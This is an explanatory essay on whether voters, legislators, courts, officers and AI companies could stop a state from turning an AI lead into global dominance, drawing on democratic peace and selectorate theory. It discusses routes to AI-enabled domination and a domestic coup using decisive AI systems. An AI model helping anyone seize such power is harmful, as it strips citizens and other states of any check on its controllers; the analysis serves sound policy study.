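# Domestic political checks on using an AI lead for global dominance

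## What an AI lead is and who at home could object to its use

A state that pulls far ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) might gain the means to dominate them. Whether it would use those means depends partly on rival governments, which could catch up, deter it or attack first, and partly on people inside the leading state. A president or party leader who tried to dominate other countries would need money, legal authority, working software and people willing to follow orders. Voters, legislators, judges, officers, officials and companies supply these things, and some of them could refuse. Political scientists have long studied such refusals over ordinary wars, and writers on AI policy have taken up the question more recently.

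Domestic checks matter to foreign governments too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that a rival that expects the United States to use powerful AI to threaten its survival may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. They look for ways Washington could make a promise of restraint believable. Several of the measures they consider concern the US government's own workings, including who holds the relevant posts, how agencies use AI internally, the rules for the most tightly restricted secret programmes, and war powers. A rival would have less reason to strike if people in the United States really could stop a president.

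### Leads and decisive advantages

An AI lead is a state's advantage over all its rivals in the capability and use of AI systems. A state can lead in one but not the other. American companies build the strongest models, while China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

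A decisive strategic advantage is much larger. It is enough power for one actor to get its way against all others and to keep doing so. No state has it. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets the threshold at complete world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of superiority, one below that threshold and one at it. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most matters, though their nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on them. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel the nuclear deterrent and leave rivals at the leader's mercy.

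Experts dispute whether AI could deliver the monopoly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who think it could. They expect AI systems to do most AI research at some point. Progress would then no longer wait on human researchers, each improvement would speed up the next, and even a small initial lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leading state would turn its systems to weapons research and production, and would end up able to neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. Forethought adds that the outcome depends on how fast the acceleration runs, how long it lasts, and whether the leading project can sustain it without outside suppliers, all of which are unknown.

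Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts the military half of this chain. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) points out that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single warhead getting through could do intolerable damage. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine did when they answered drones with jamming and plain netting. His case is strong for the weapons that exist now. It is weaker against the believers' claim, since they expect AI to make finding weapons easier than hiding them, and nobody can test that yet. Domestic restraint matters whoever is right, because most countries have no nuclear weapons, as Weisiger notes, and a state with subnuclear dominance could do a great deal to them.

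### The size of the American lead

The United States leads in AI, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. In late November 2026, the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reported these scores, put China's lag at three to six months and said it might be growing to nine. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which pushed the Chinese models down slightly.

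The gap looks very small on other tests. On 5 October 2026, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% on LiveBench, a general benchmark, down from 9% in May. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. These percentages are hard to interpret because two models can score alike on familiar tasks and differ widely on the hardest ones. Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

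Estimates in months are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*).

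The American lead looks largest in hacking. In July, CAISI and the British AI Security Institute published a joint test, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2% against 32.2% for Kimi K3. They gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. Measured in time, though, the lead may be little more than half a year. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

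The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Computing power determines both how many copies of a model a state can run and how good its next model will be, so a country whose models are only slightly better than a rival's may still use AI on a much larger scale. Even so, a lead in models of well under a year falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, unless the acceleration that Amadori and colleagues describe begins before the lead is lost.

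"Dominance" in American policy documents generally means leadership in technology and markets. NIST, for example, describes CAISI as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the tasks it lists under the administration's AI Action Plan are to assess American and foreign systems, their adoption abroad, security flaws and foreign influence. Dominating other states means making them submit in matters they would otherwise decide for themselves. A government can want the best AI industry in the world without wanting to dominate other states, but some policies, such as a ban on chip exports, can serve either aim.

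### Four routes from a lead to domination

The most violent route is a disarming first strike, in which the leading state destroys a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can fire them. The attacker would have to locate submarines and mobile launchers, hit nearly all of them at once and intercept missiles fired by any that survived. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals where submarines that now rely on stealth are. Weisiger thinks no rational leader would try such a strike, because the attacker would need near-perfect confidence that every step would work.

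A threat might make the strike unnecessary. A state with overwhelming superiority could order a rival to shut down its AI data centres without spelling out what would happen if it refused. Amadori and colleagues list forcibly ending all other AI programmes, by threat or by attack, among the uses of a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy whom they quote, proposes a softer version in which the United States waits until its victory is clear and then offers China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on the spread of advanced AI. He expects China to accept because it would have no other option, which makes the offer hard to distinguish from coercion.

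Covert and cyber operations could weaken a rival without an open threat. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Weisiger considers hacking the field where AI is most likely to outclass humans, but he notes that Russia, with every reason to use its full arsenal against Ukraine, has not disabled Ukrainian society, and that attackers have no reliable way into systems kept off all networks. The July tests are consistent with both views. The leading American models completed on average 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, though nobody was defending it. All 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours.

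The slowest route is economic, in which a country outgrows its rivals and denies them the chips or models they might use to keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the country with the most advanced chips could outproduce the rest, because AI systems that work like skilled staff turn capital into labour. Forethought imagines a leading project automating more than 99% of the economy. Denying rivals the technology is already American policy, whatever its purpose. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that lend computing power to Chinese firms, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it lacks chips. American developers are also trying to stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which US agencies accused Chinese companies of in September. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, however, says Chinese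 researchers are adapting their models to domestic hardware, and he thinks their progress casts doubt on lasting American supremacy.

These routes give people at home very different opportunities to object. A first strike is an act of war that someone must decide to launch and officers must carry out. Only a few dozen people may know about a secret cyber operation. Export controls are public, but they look like ordinary trade policy, and there may never be a vote on domination itself. The winner must then keep control of what it has won. Weisiger recalls that the United States did not lack military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the government it wanted. Occupying and running a country has so far taken far more people than defeating it, and any of them can refuse to take part.

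### Who can refuse, and what

A domestic check is the ability of a person or group inside a state to block, delay or punish a leader's decision. Its strength depends on what they can withhold and how easily the leader can get it elsewhere.

| Actor | What it can withhold | How that might stop or hinder domination |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Votes | They remove a government that started an unwanted war |
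| Legislators | Money, legal authority | They refuse funds or permission to use force |
| Judges | Legal authority | They rule an order or a seizure of property unlawful |
| Party leaders and ministers | Political support | They threaten to replace the leader |
| Officers and soldiers | Obedience | They refuse to launch an attack or police an occupation |
| Civil servants and intelligence staff | Information, labour | They decline to plan an operation, or disclose it |
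| AI and chip companies and their engineers | Labour, models, chips | They refuse to adapt a system for an attack |

In an autocracy the rows for voters and judges are mostly empty, and more rests on party leaders and officers.

Companies are a new addition to the groups that could object, because private firms build the leading American models and a president who wanted to use them against another country would first have to obtain them. That may not be hard. Patell and Guest cite military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as evidence that the government is already buying. Forethought expects a government to take control of any company that became powerful enough to rival it, by force if necessary. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the Trump administration was debating in June 2026 how best to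 release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which suggests that developers already lack full control over their own products. A company's refusal is therefore most effective when courts or legislators protect the company from seizure.

Voters may not want to object. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it.

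Blocking stops a decision before it takes effect, as when a legislature denies funding. Delay only postpones it, but if the lead is seven months long, a seven-month lawsuit or budget fight might let a rival catch up, which would have the same effect as a veto. This holds only if the leading laboratories stop advancing while their rivals continue. If leads compound, a postponed operation may become easier. A short lead also gives political leaders an argument for skipping procedure.

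Political punishment comes after a leader acts, so it restrains only a leader who fears it in advance. American voters choose a president every four years and a House of Representatives every two, so a lead could appear, be used and disappear between elections. The punishment may also be too small to deter. Patell and Guest observe that a penalty deters only if it exceeds what an aggressive leader expects to gain, and the gains from a decisive strategic advantage could be far larger than any ordinary political penalty.

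There are four competing positions on how well these checks work. Scholars of the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never fight each other, give reasons to expect restraint from elected governments, whose leaders must answer to a public that bears the burdens of war. Selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by whose support they need to stay in office, suggests that elected leaders hold back only when a war is risky or burdensome, and a large AI lead might make it neither. Scholars of autocratic elites reply that generals and party colleagues check many autocrats too, because they can remove them. All these checks depend on soldiers, officials and engineers being able to refuse to cooperate, and writers on AI and the concentration of power fear that AI will replace these people.

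## The view that elected governments would be restrained

The idea that governments answerable to their people start fewer wars goes back to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated by Ian Johnston in 2012), Kant expected subjects to think hard before agreeing to a war if their government needed their consent, because they would have to fight, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the damage and carry a debt that new wars would keep them from ever paying off. A ruler who owns the state, he wrote, gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces when he goes to war, so he can start one for petty reasons and leave the diplomats to justify it.

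Kant called the first kind of state "republican" and warned against confusing it with a democratic one. A republic in his sense governs through representatives and keeps the executive separate from the legislature. He thought direct democracy was a form of despotism, because the same majority makes the decisions and carries them out against anyone who disagrees. By this standard, a country with fair elections still falls short if its president can order an attack without anyone else's approval.

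Kant also saw that a ruler might get around this restraint by borrowing, which lets a government fight now and pay later. He therefore wanted to forbid states to take on debt for their foreign affairs. Citizens hesitate only over burdens they expect to feel. If machines fought a war and a booming economy paid for it, citizens would have much less to fear.

### How elections, debate and norms might prevent war

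Political scientists have since divided Kant's argument into separate causal mechanisms. *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (Rosato 2003) sets out six and criticises them all. Five are institutional and start from the accountability of leaders to voters. Leaders want to stay in office, opposition parties benefit when policies are unpopular, and a free press and regular elections let voters judge a government and remove it. A leader therefore needs broad support before starting a large war.

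The public may withhold that support because war is expensive and deadly. Organised groups may withhold it too. Firms that trade abroad stand to lose business, and influential liberals may oppose attacking a country they regard as liberal. Winning them over takes time, so democracies will probably mobilise slowly, which gives diplomats a chance to settle the dispute. It also happens in public, which should make a surprise attack hard to launch.

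Some of these institutional mechanisms would work better than others on a state with an AI lead. Slow mobilisation and the lack of surprise restrain a government only if it must call up troops and argue its case in public, and a cyber operation run from existing data centres requires neither. Opposition from business seems more durable, because American firms that sell to a rival or buy from its factories would lose money if its economy collapsed, however easily their government caused the collapse. Even that opposition would weaken if AI made the leading economy self-sufficient.

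The fifth institutional mechanism concerns information. A leader who expects voters and opponents to judge the result will enter only disputes that matter to him, that he can probably win and that will be popular. When he stands firm, the other side can infer that he means it. Two democracies can therefore settle a dispute without fighting to find out who is more determined. However, the same reasoning implies that an elected leader will be readier to fight when victory looks certain, which is central to selectorate theorists' own explanation of the democratic peace.

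The remaining mechanism is a norm of settling conflicts without violence, which politicians learn as they rise through elections and bargaining, and which they try to follow abroad. They respect another democracy's government as just and trust it not to attack, because they expect its leaders to have the same habits. This restraint does not depend on how much leaders expect to lose in a war, so it could survive a technology that reduced those losses. But it does not extend to dictatorships, which democratic leaders neither trust nor respect in this way. They may see a dictatorship as a government at war with its own people, which can become a reason to attack it.

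### Strong evidence for pairs of democracies, weak evidence for democracies in general

Researchers distinguish two forms of the democratic peace. The dyadic form holds that two democracies rarely or never fight each other, while the monadic form holds that democracies are more peaceful towards all states.

The dyadic form has strong statistical support. Something else, such as wealth or a shared alliance, might make certain countries both democratic and peaceful. Researchers normally control for suspected factors in a regression, but that does not account for factors nobody has thought of. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, instead calculated how strong an unknown factor would have to be to explain away the whole association. They used a nonparametric method, which does not assume a particular mathematical form for the relationship. The factor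 would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs, so even if every pair of democracies had it, no more than about 2% of the other pairs could. Imai and Lo calculate that the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Campbell, Cranmer and Desmarais (2018) raise a different objection in *Triangulating War*. They argue that wars are connected, so studying countries in pairs hides part of the cause. Suppose that two democracies are both fighting the same autocracy. If they also fought each other, each would have to divide its forces and would weaken a country that was wearing down its enemy. They therefore have good reason to stay at peace whatever their form of government. When Campbell and colleagues included such shared enemies in a statistical model of the whole network of military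 disputes, the democratic peace disappeared. After further controls, pairs of democracies looked more prone to conflict than pairs of a democracy and an autocracy.

Imai and Lo, writing three years later, concluded that no confounding factor identified so far was strong enough to overturn the finding. That does not fully answer the network objection, which concerns pairs of states influencing one another rather than hidden traits of certain pairs. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of studies have found the pattern, and it would be rash to discard it because of one model. But if they are right that democracies keep the peace because they have common enemies, a state that used an AI lead to subdue those enemies would also remove a reason not to attack other democracies.

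The monadic form, which holds that democracies are more peaceful in general, has much less support. Campbell and colleagues summarise the standard finding as that democracies are peaceful towards each other but no less likely to get into conflict overall. They also report an objection to the normative mechanism, that politicians who carried peaceful habits abroad would be more peaceful towards everyone.

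This difference matters because the main rival of the United States in AI is China, a one-party state. The well-supported finding does not cover that pair, and the mechanisms behind it give reasons to expect conflict. According to Rosato's summary, democracies fight non-democracies to defend themselves, to pre-empt a state that may become aggressive later, or because they wrongly believe that no peaceful bargain is available. An American president could cite self-defense, pre-emption or the lack of a peaceful bargain to justify attacking a Chinese AI project that seemed close to success.

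The dyadic finding is more comforting for countries such as Japan or Britain, democracies with much weaker AI industries than the United States. Their protection would still depend on whether American leaders saw them as democracies. Supporters of the normative mechanism accept that a democracy may fight another that it does not recognise as one, for instance because the other country democratised only recently or does not fit policymakers' definition of democracy.

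### Rosato's critique and the replies

Rosato accepts that democracies rarely fight each other but doubts that democracy is the reason. If democracy leads to norms or constraints that in turn lead to peace, he argues, each step should be visible in the historical record. He looks for the steps one at a time and does not find them.

For the normative mechanism, he first asks which wars liberal principles allow. These are wars of self-defence and interventions to stop grave abuses or create the conditions for freedom. He then turns to the wars that European powers and others fought between 1815 and 1975 against peoples outside the system of recognised states. A standard dataset lists 108 of them. Liberal democracies took part in 66, although only a handful of such democracies existed. Half of the 66 were against previously independent peoples and half were against existing colonies.

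Some of these conquests were plainly for profit, while others were meant to keep a rival out. Britain tried to conquer Afghanistan in 1838 to create a buffer against Russia, and France invaded Tunisia in 1881 because it feared Italy would occupy it. Rosato does not count these as defensive wars, since neither Russia nor Italy had yet done anything to take the territory. The motive resembles one argument for an AI race, that a state must seize an advantage because a rival might otherwise get it first.

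The British case is weaker evidence against this view than the French one. Most British adults could not vote in 1838, so the people who would bear the burdens of war had little say, and Kant's argument gives little reason to expect restraint. France invaded Tunisia in 1881 even though all adult men could vote.

Rosato is equally negative about the institutional mechanisms. He finds that elected leaders are not especially accountable to peace-loving publics or anti-war groups, and that democracies are not particularly slow to mobilise and are capable of surprise attack. He also thinks open political competition does not reliably show an opponent how determined a democracy is.

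Rosato's critics answered in the same journal two years later. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, object that most of these theories are probabilistic, so a list of exceptions cannot refute them. They add that some of his examples support the theories he attacks, and they accuse him of choosing cases and data without regard to selection bias. A leader who fears the voters may never start a dispute, and a study that looks only at disputes will miss that restraint. Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, says that Rosato overlooks the theory's dyadic logic, which concerns how two democracies behave towards each other. Rosato also contributed *Explaining the Democratic Peace* (2005) to the exchange.

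Both replies are reasonable defences of the democratic peace as a scientific theory, but they offer less reassurance that democracy would restrain a state with an AI lead. If Kinsella is right, the 66 wars do not count against the theory, because there was no democracy on the other side. But a dominant state would find it easiest to attack people like these, who were far weaker and had no recognised democratic government. The point about probabilities has a similar limit. A general tendency towards restraint is reassuring when there are many wars and each is limited, but a decisive strategic advantage would last, so a single exception could lead to permanent dominance.

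### The case for a democratic lead

Several influential people in AI want democracies to get ahead and stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

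Aschenbrenner concludes from this that democracies must build superintelligence first. A dictator who had it could impose his will abroad and make his rule at home permanent, with robot police and soldiers programmed to obey him and AI systems checking every citizen for dissent. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy partly because he thinks its values are better, but also because he does not know what the right values are and wants to keep the institutions through which societies can discover and correct their mistakes.

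He also wants the lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controlled its systems, but a country two months ahead would fall behind if it did. Epoch AI has measured an American lead of about seven months, which would barely cover such a pause. He argues that the United States should then use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons, when it offered help with peaceful uses in return for a non-proliferation regime backed by American military power.

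That plan involves some domination in the sense used in the first section, since other states would have to accept American rules. Those rules could be worth having. But the plan gives the leading government a respectable reason to coerce others, and voters who might oppose open conquest could well support coercion in the name of safety.

Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with this much power would find it hard to resist using it, and hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution to restrain their leaders. His conclusion does not depend entirely on that hope, because even an unrestrained United States might be a better hegemon than an unrestrained China. A country under American dominance would find this much less reassuring than a claim that the United States could not act without restraint.

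Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a related position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the unrivalled position democracies held when the Soviet Union dissolved. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) places Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the advocates of an American-led effort. It also cites a US congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

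Katzke and Futerman argue against this strategy while granting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That owner, they argue, would be a company, a project leader or some part of the national security establishment. A system that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably also overpower opponents inside the United States, so the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A coup would become far more likely to succeed. The constitutional checks that made an American victory preferable would then restrain these people only if they chose to comply.

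They think the race itself would make this worse, because a government in a hurry would build the system in secret and without public input. They compare the safeguard they have in mind to a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders. The system would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Designing it would take political philosophy and law as well as engineering, and a race might leave no time for the philosophy or the law.

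The argument is strong against anyone who believes both that superintelligence would be decisive abroad and that American institutions would restrain it, but weaker against someone who expects a smaller advantage. The United States has long had an army capable of overpowering its civilians, and no president has used it to end elections. A president who tried would have needed many soldiers to cooperate. Much therefore depends on whether AI would remove that need, and on whether one group or several competing groups would control the best systems.

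Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that neither race, but will race if it expects the other to. If they are right, a democracy gains a great deal if it can make other governments believe its promises.

### What a democracy's promise is worth

In the 1990s the political scientist James Fearon argued that leaders who back down from a public position suffer political damage at home, which he called audience costs. For example, voters may punish a leader who threatens war and then gives way. A leader who was bluffing would therefore avoid making the threat in public, so the other side has reason to believe a leader who does make it. If voters can punish their leaders more easily than an autocrat's subjects can, a democracy's public commitments should be more credible.

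Scholars dispute how much audience costs restrain elected governments in practice. Campbell and colleagues note that critics have found little empirical support for these costs, and that by the same logic some single-party autocracies should face them too.

Fearon's theory mainly concerned threats, where a leader who breaks his word looks weak. Patell and Guest apply it to an AI-leading state's promise of restraint, meaning a commitment not to threaten an adversary's survival even after gaining the power to do so. A leader who broke that promise would look strong, and his country might be richer and safer as a result, so they doubt that American voters would punish him. They do cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but answering a survey is very different from voting against a president who has just defeated China.

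Their central condition can be written as arithmetic. Suppose a leader has already given up S to show good intentions, would gain G from dominating the adversary, and would suffer a penalty C only if he broke his promise not to do so. If ordinary peaceful relations count as zero, breaking the promise gives him G − S − C and keeping it gives him −S. Since he loses S either way, he keeps the promise only if C is greater than G.

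Spending heavily on signs of goodwill does little to prove that a country is peaceful, because the money is gone whatever the country does later. An aggressive government would willingly spend it too, since it needs to avoid an attack while it builds its advantage, and it gains even more from that delay than a peaceful government does. Its adversary therefore couldn't tell the two apart by their spending. Only a penalty that a government suffers if it breaks its promise can distinguish them, and the penalty has to be large enough to deter the most aggressive government the adversary can plausibly imagine.

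Two problems make such a penalty hard to arrange. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. The government makes its promise while other countries can still hurt it, but has to keep the promise after they no longer can. Other states usually punish a promise-breaker in later dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need to deal with them. Financial penalties also shrink relative to the economy. Aschenbrenner thinks annual growth in the tens of percent is plausible. At 30% a year, an economy grows almost 14-fold in a decade, so a forfeit worth 10% of national income when the promise is made would be worth less than 1% ten years later.

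The type shift problem is that a government that sincerely means to hold back may change its mind once domination is within reach, or a different government may replace it. Elections make democratic leaders accountable, but they also worsen this problem in one respect, because the president who makes a promise will not be in office for long. A foreign government would have to trust successors who have not been chosen yet. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy could help by providing fresh evidence about each new group of leaders, but leaders can give private assurances without meaning them, so these prove little by themselves.

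Patell and Guest think audience costs would still be above zero. A United States that simply outgrew its rivals might prefer being admired to ruling the world as a tyrant. They do not expect this preference to be enough, so they look for penalties that do not depend on voters. The United States could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its word. They consider AI chips the most promising candidate. American companies could keep large numbers of them in a country over which Washington has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips after an attack. Unlike money, the chips could stay there indefinitely while remaining useful to their owners. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise, and a state strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might be able to take the chips back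 by force. Patell and Guest say that such schemes are far outside current policy and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

Their definition of restraint is also narrow. It rules out threats to another country's survival but allows a great deal of lesser coercion. Even a fully credible promise of this kind would protect China only from something like a disarming attack that ended in conquest. It would not necessarily prevent economic strangulation or orders about which technologies China may build, as long as the country survived.

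A promise of restraint is more likely to reassure a rival that is unsure what is coming. To attack out of fear, the rival has to believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50% chance, taking the earlier ones as given. They would then put the overall danger at 12.5%. American measures that reduced only the last figure to 25% would lower the total to about 6%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look like the greater risk. China might also need to trust the promise for only a few years, if it expected to catch up by then.

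## The view that democracies avoid only the wars they might lose

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow, Siverson and Smith, 1999) uses selectorate theory to argue that democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a defeat, so they start only wars they expect to win. If this is right, a large AI lead would remove much of what makes an elected government cautious about war.

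*Chapter 6 Selectorate theory (Week 8)*, a set of course notes, summarises their objections to both kinds of explanation in the last section. Arguments from institutions mostly rested on the unsupported assertion that democratic leaders were more constrained. Arguments from norms could not explain why democracies run covert operations against each other or conquered colonies.

### How leaders keep their supporters

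The theory starts from the sizes of two groups, the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In an American presidential election, S is roughly the registered voters, and W is the voters who deliver a majority of the Electoral College. A British prime minister in a two-party contest needs just over half the votes in just over half the seats, so W can be about a quarter of the voters. In an autocracy, W may be a small circle of officers and officials.

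Leaders reward these supporters with public goods, such as defence or clean air, which everyone receives, and private goods, such as contracts or cash, which go only to the coalition. A billion dollars is a million dollars each for 1,000 supporters but only $20 each for 50 million, so a leader with the larger coalition would do better to spend it on a policy that benefits all of them. Leaders with large coalitions therefore depend on policies that work, including in war.

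"Public" here refers only to people in the leader's own country. Subduing a foreign rival can therefore be a public good if it makes those citizens safer or richer, regardless of how it affects the people subdued.

The ratio of W to S affects how loyal supporters are. Anyone who helps a challenger take power risks being left out of the new coalition. If the challenger picks his supporters at random, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being included. If he spent the whole budget R on private goods, each member of his coalition would get R/W. The expected value of switching sides is therefore (W/S) × (R/W), or R/S.

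The incumbent needs to give each of his W supporters slightly more than R/S, which takes about W/S of the budget. Buying the loyalty of 1,000 people in a selectorate of a million therefore takes about 0.1% of the budget, while buying the loyalty of half the selectorate takes about half. This version leaves out public goods and assumes that supporters have no power of their own, but it explains why a leader with a small coalition and a large selectorate can survive bad policies. According to the Independent Institute's review of the 2003 book, autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, although democracies appear to give their citizens more peace and prosperity.

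### Why a large coalition supports a bigger war effort

Suppose a country is already at war, and extra effort would take an amount g from the budget and raise the chance of victory by d. Victory is worth v to each member of the coalition. If the leader makes no extra effort, he can share g among the coalition as private goods, so each member gets g/W. A member therefore prefers the extra effort if

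d × v > g/W, which is the same as W > g/(d × v).

With g = 20, d = 0.3 and v = 1, the threshold is a coalition of about 67 members. In a coalition of ten, each member would give up 2 units of private goods for an expected gain of 0.3, and would rather keep the goods. In a coalition of 10,000, each would give up only 0.002 units for the same expected gain, because the private goods are divided among the members but the benefit of victory is not.

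The view that democracies avoid only the wars they might lose simplifies the argument in the 1999 article. Democracies shift more resources into a war than autocracies do, which gives them a military advantage and makes them unattractive targets.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, also consider the leader's time in office. In their model, a new leader does not know which supporters he likes and trusts. He gradually finds out and replaces the ones he dislikes, so those who remain grow more confident of keeping their places. Private goods then become a more effective way to keep their support, and the leader spends less on a dispute with another country.

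An example with invented inputs illustrates the size of the effect in their formulas. The budget is 100, the price of public goods and the size of the selectorate are both 1, and the leader has a five-in-nine chance of spotting each disliked supporter in any period. A new leader who needs the support of a tenth of the selectorate spends about 22 on a dispute, but only about 8 after a long time in office. For a leader who needs half the selectorate, spending falls from 33 to 25. The pattern holds generally in the model: leaders with large coalitions make more effort, and their effort falls less over time.

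### The choice between war and a settlement

A leader who wants to stay in office compares his chance of doing so if he goes to war with his chance if he settles. Suppose, for illustration, that a democratic leader keeps his job with probability 0.9 if he wins a war, 0.1 if he loses and 0.7 if he settles. If his chance of winning is p, his chance of staying in office after going to war is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds 0.7 only when p is above 0.75.

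An autocrat keeps his job with probability 0.9 after a victory, 0.7 after a defeat and 0.8 after a settlement, so he does better by fighting than by settling whenever p, his probability of winning, is above 0.5. A democrat is just as secure after a victory, but he needs better odds before fighting because defeat would probably end his career.

| Chance of winning the war | Democrat's chance of staying in office if he fights (0.70 if he settles) | Autocrat's chance of staying in office if he fights (0.80 if he settles) |
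|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Past conflicts include examples of each outcome. Valenzuela Correa and Smith note that Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, ordered the bombing of an Iraqi nuclear facility three weeks before the election of June 1981, and that his party then finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its main rival. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the failure at Suez in 1956. Saddam Hussein, who had been in power for ten years, invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed and stayed in office.

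The same arithmetic can explain the democratic peace without relying on shared values. If two democracies agree on the odds, they cannot both expect a better than 75% chance of winning, so at least one would rather settle. Each also knows that the other would put great effort into a war. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors therefore expect a democracy to back down when a much stronger democracy threatens it.

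This makes the democratic peace less reassuring for the allies of a state with an AI lead. Two democracies may avoid war because the weaker one does what the stronger one wants. That would also count as peace in statistics on war, so even Imai and Lo's very robust finding does not measure how much the weaker democracies conceded.

### How an AI lead would change the choice

If a large AI lead raised the chance of winning to 0.97, both leaders in the illustration would now fight. War would raise the democrat's chance of staying in office from 0.70 to about 0.88, and the autocrat's from 0.80 to about 0.89. The democrat gains more because a settlement would leave him less secure than the autocrat. With these numbers, he gains more whenever the chance of winning is above about 83%. Other numbers would change that threshold, and a democrat who was already very popular might gain little from a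 war. But a leader who holds back mainly because he might lose has little reason to do so when the risk of losing is 3%.

AI might also reduce the effort a war requires. In the earlier calculation, an effort of 20 units was worthwhile only for coalitions of at least 67 people. If AI cut the effort to 2 units and that smaller effort improved the odds of winning just as much, a coalition of seven would be enough. Autocrats would then make the same effort as democrats in more wars, and a democracy would lose some of its military advantage over an equally advanced autocracy. AI might also reduce the number of supporters a leader needs.

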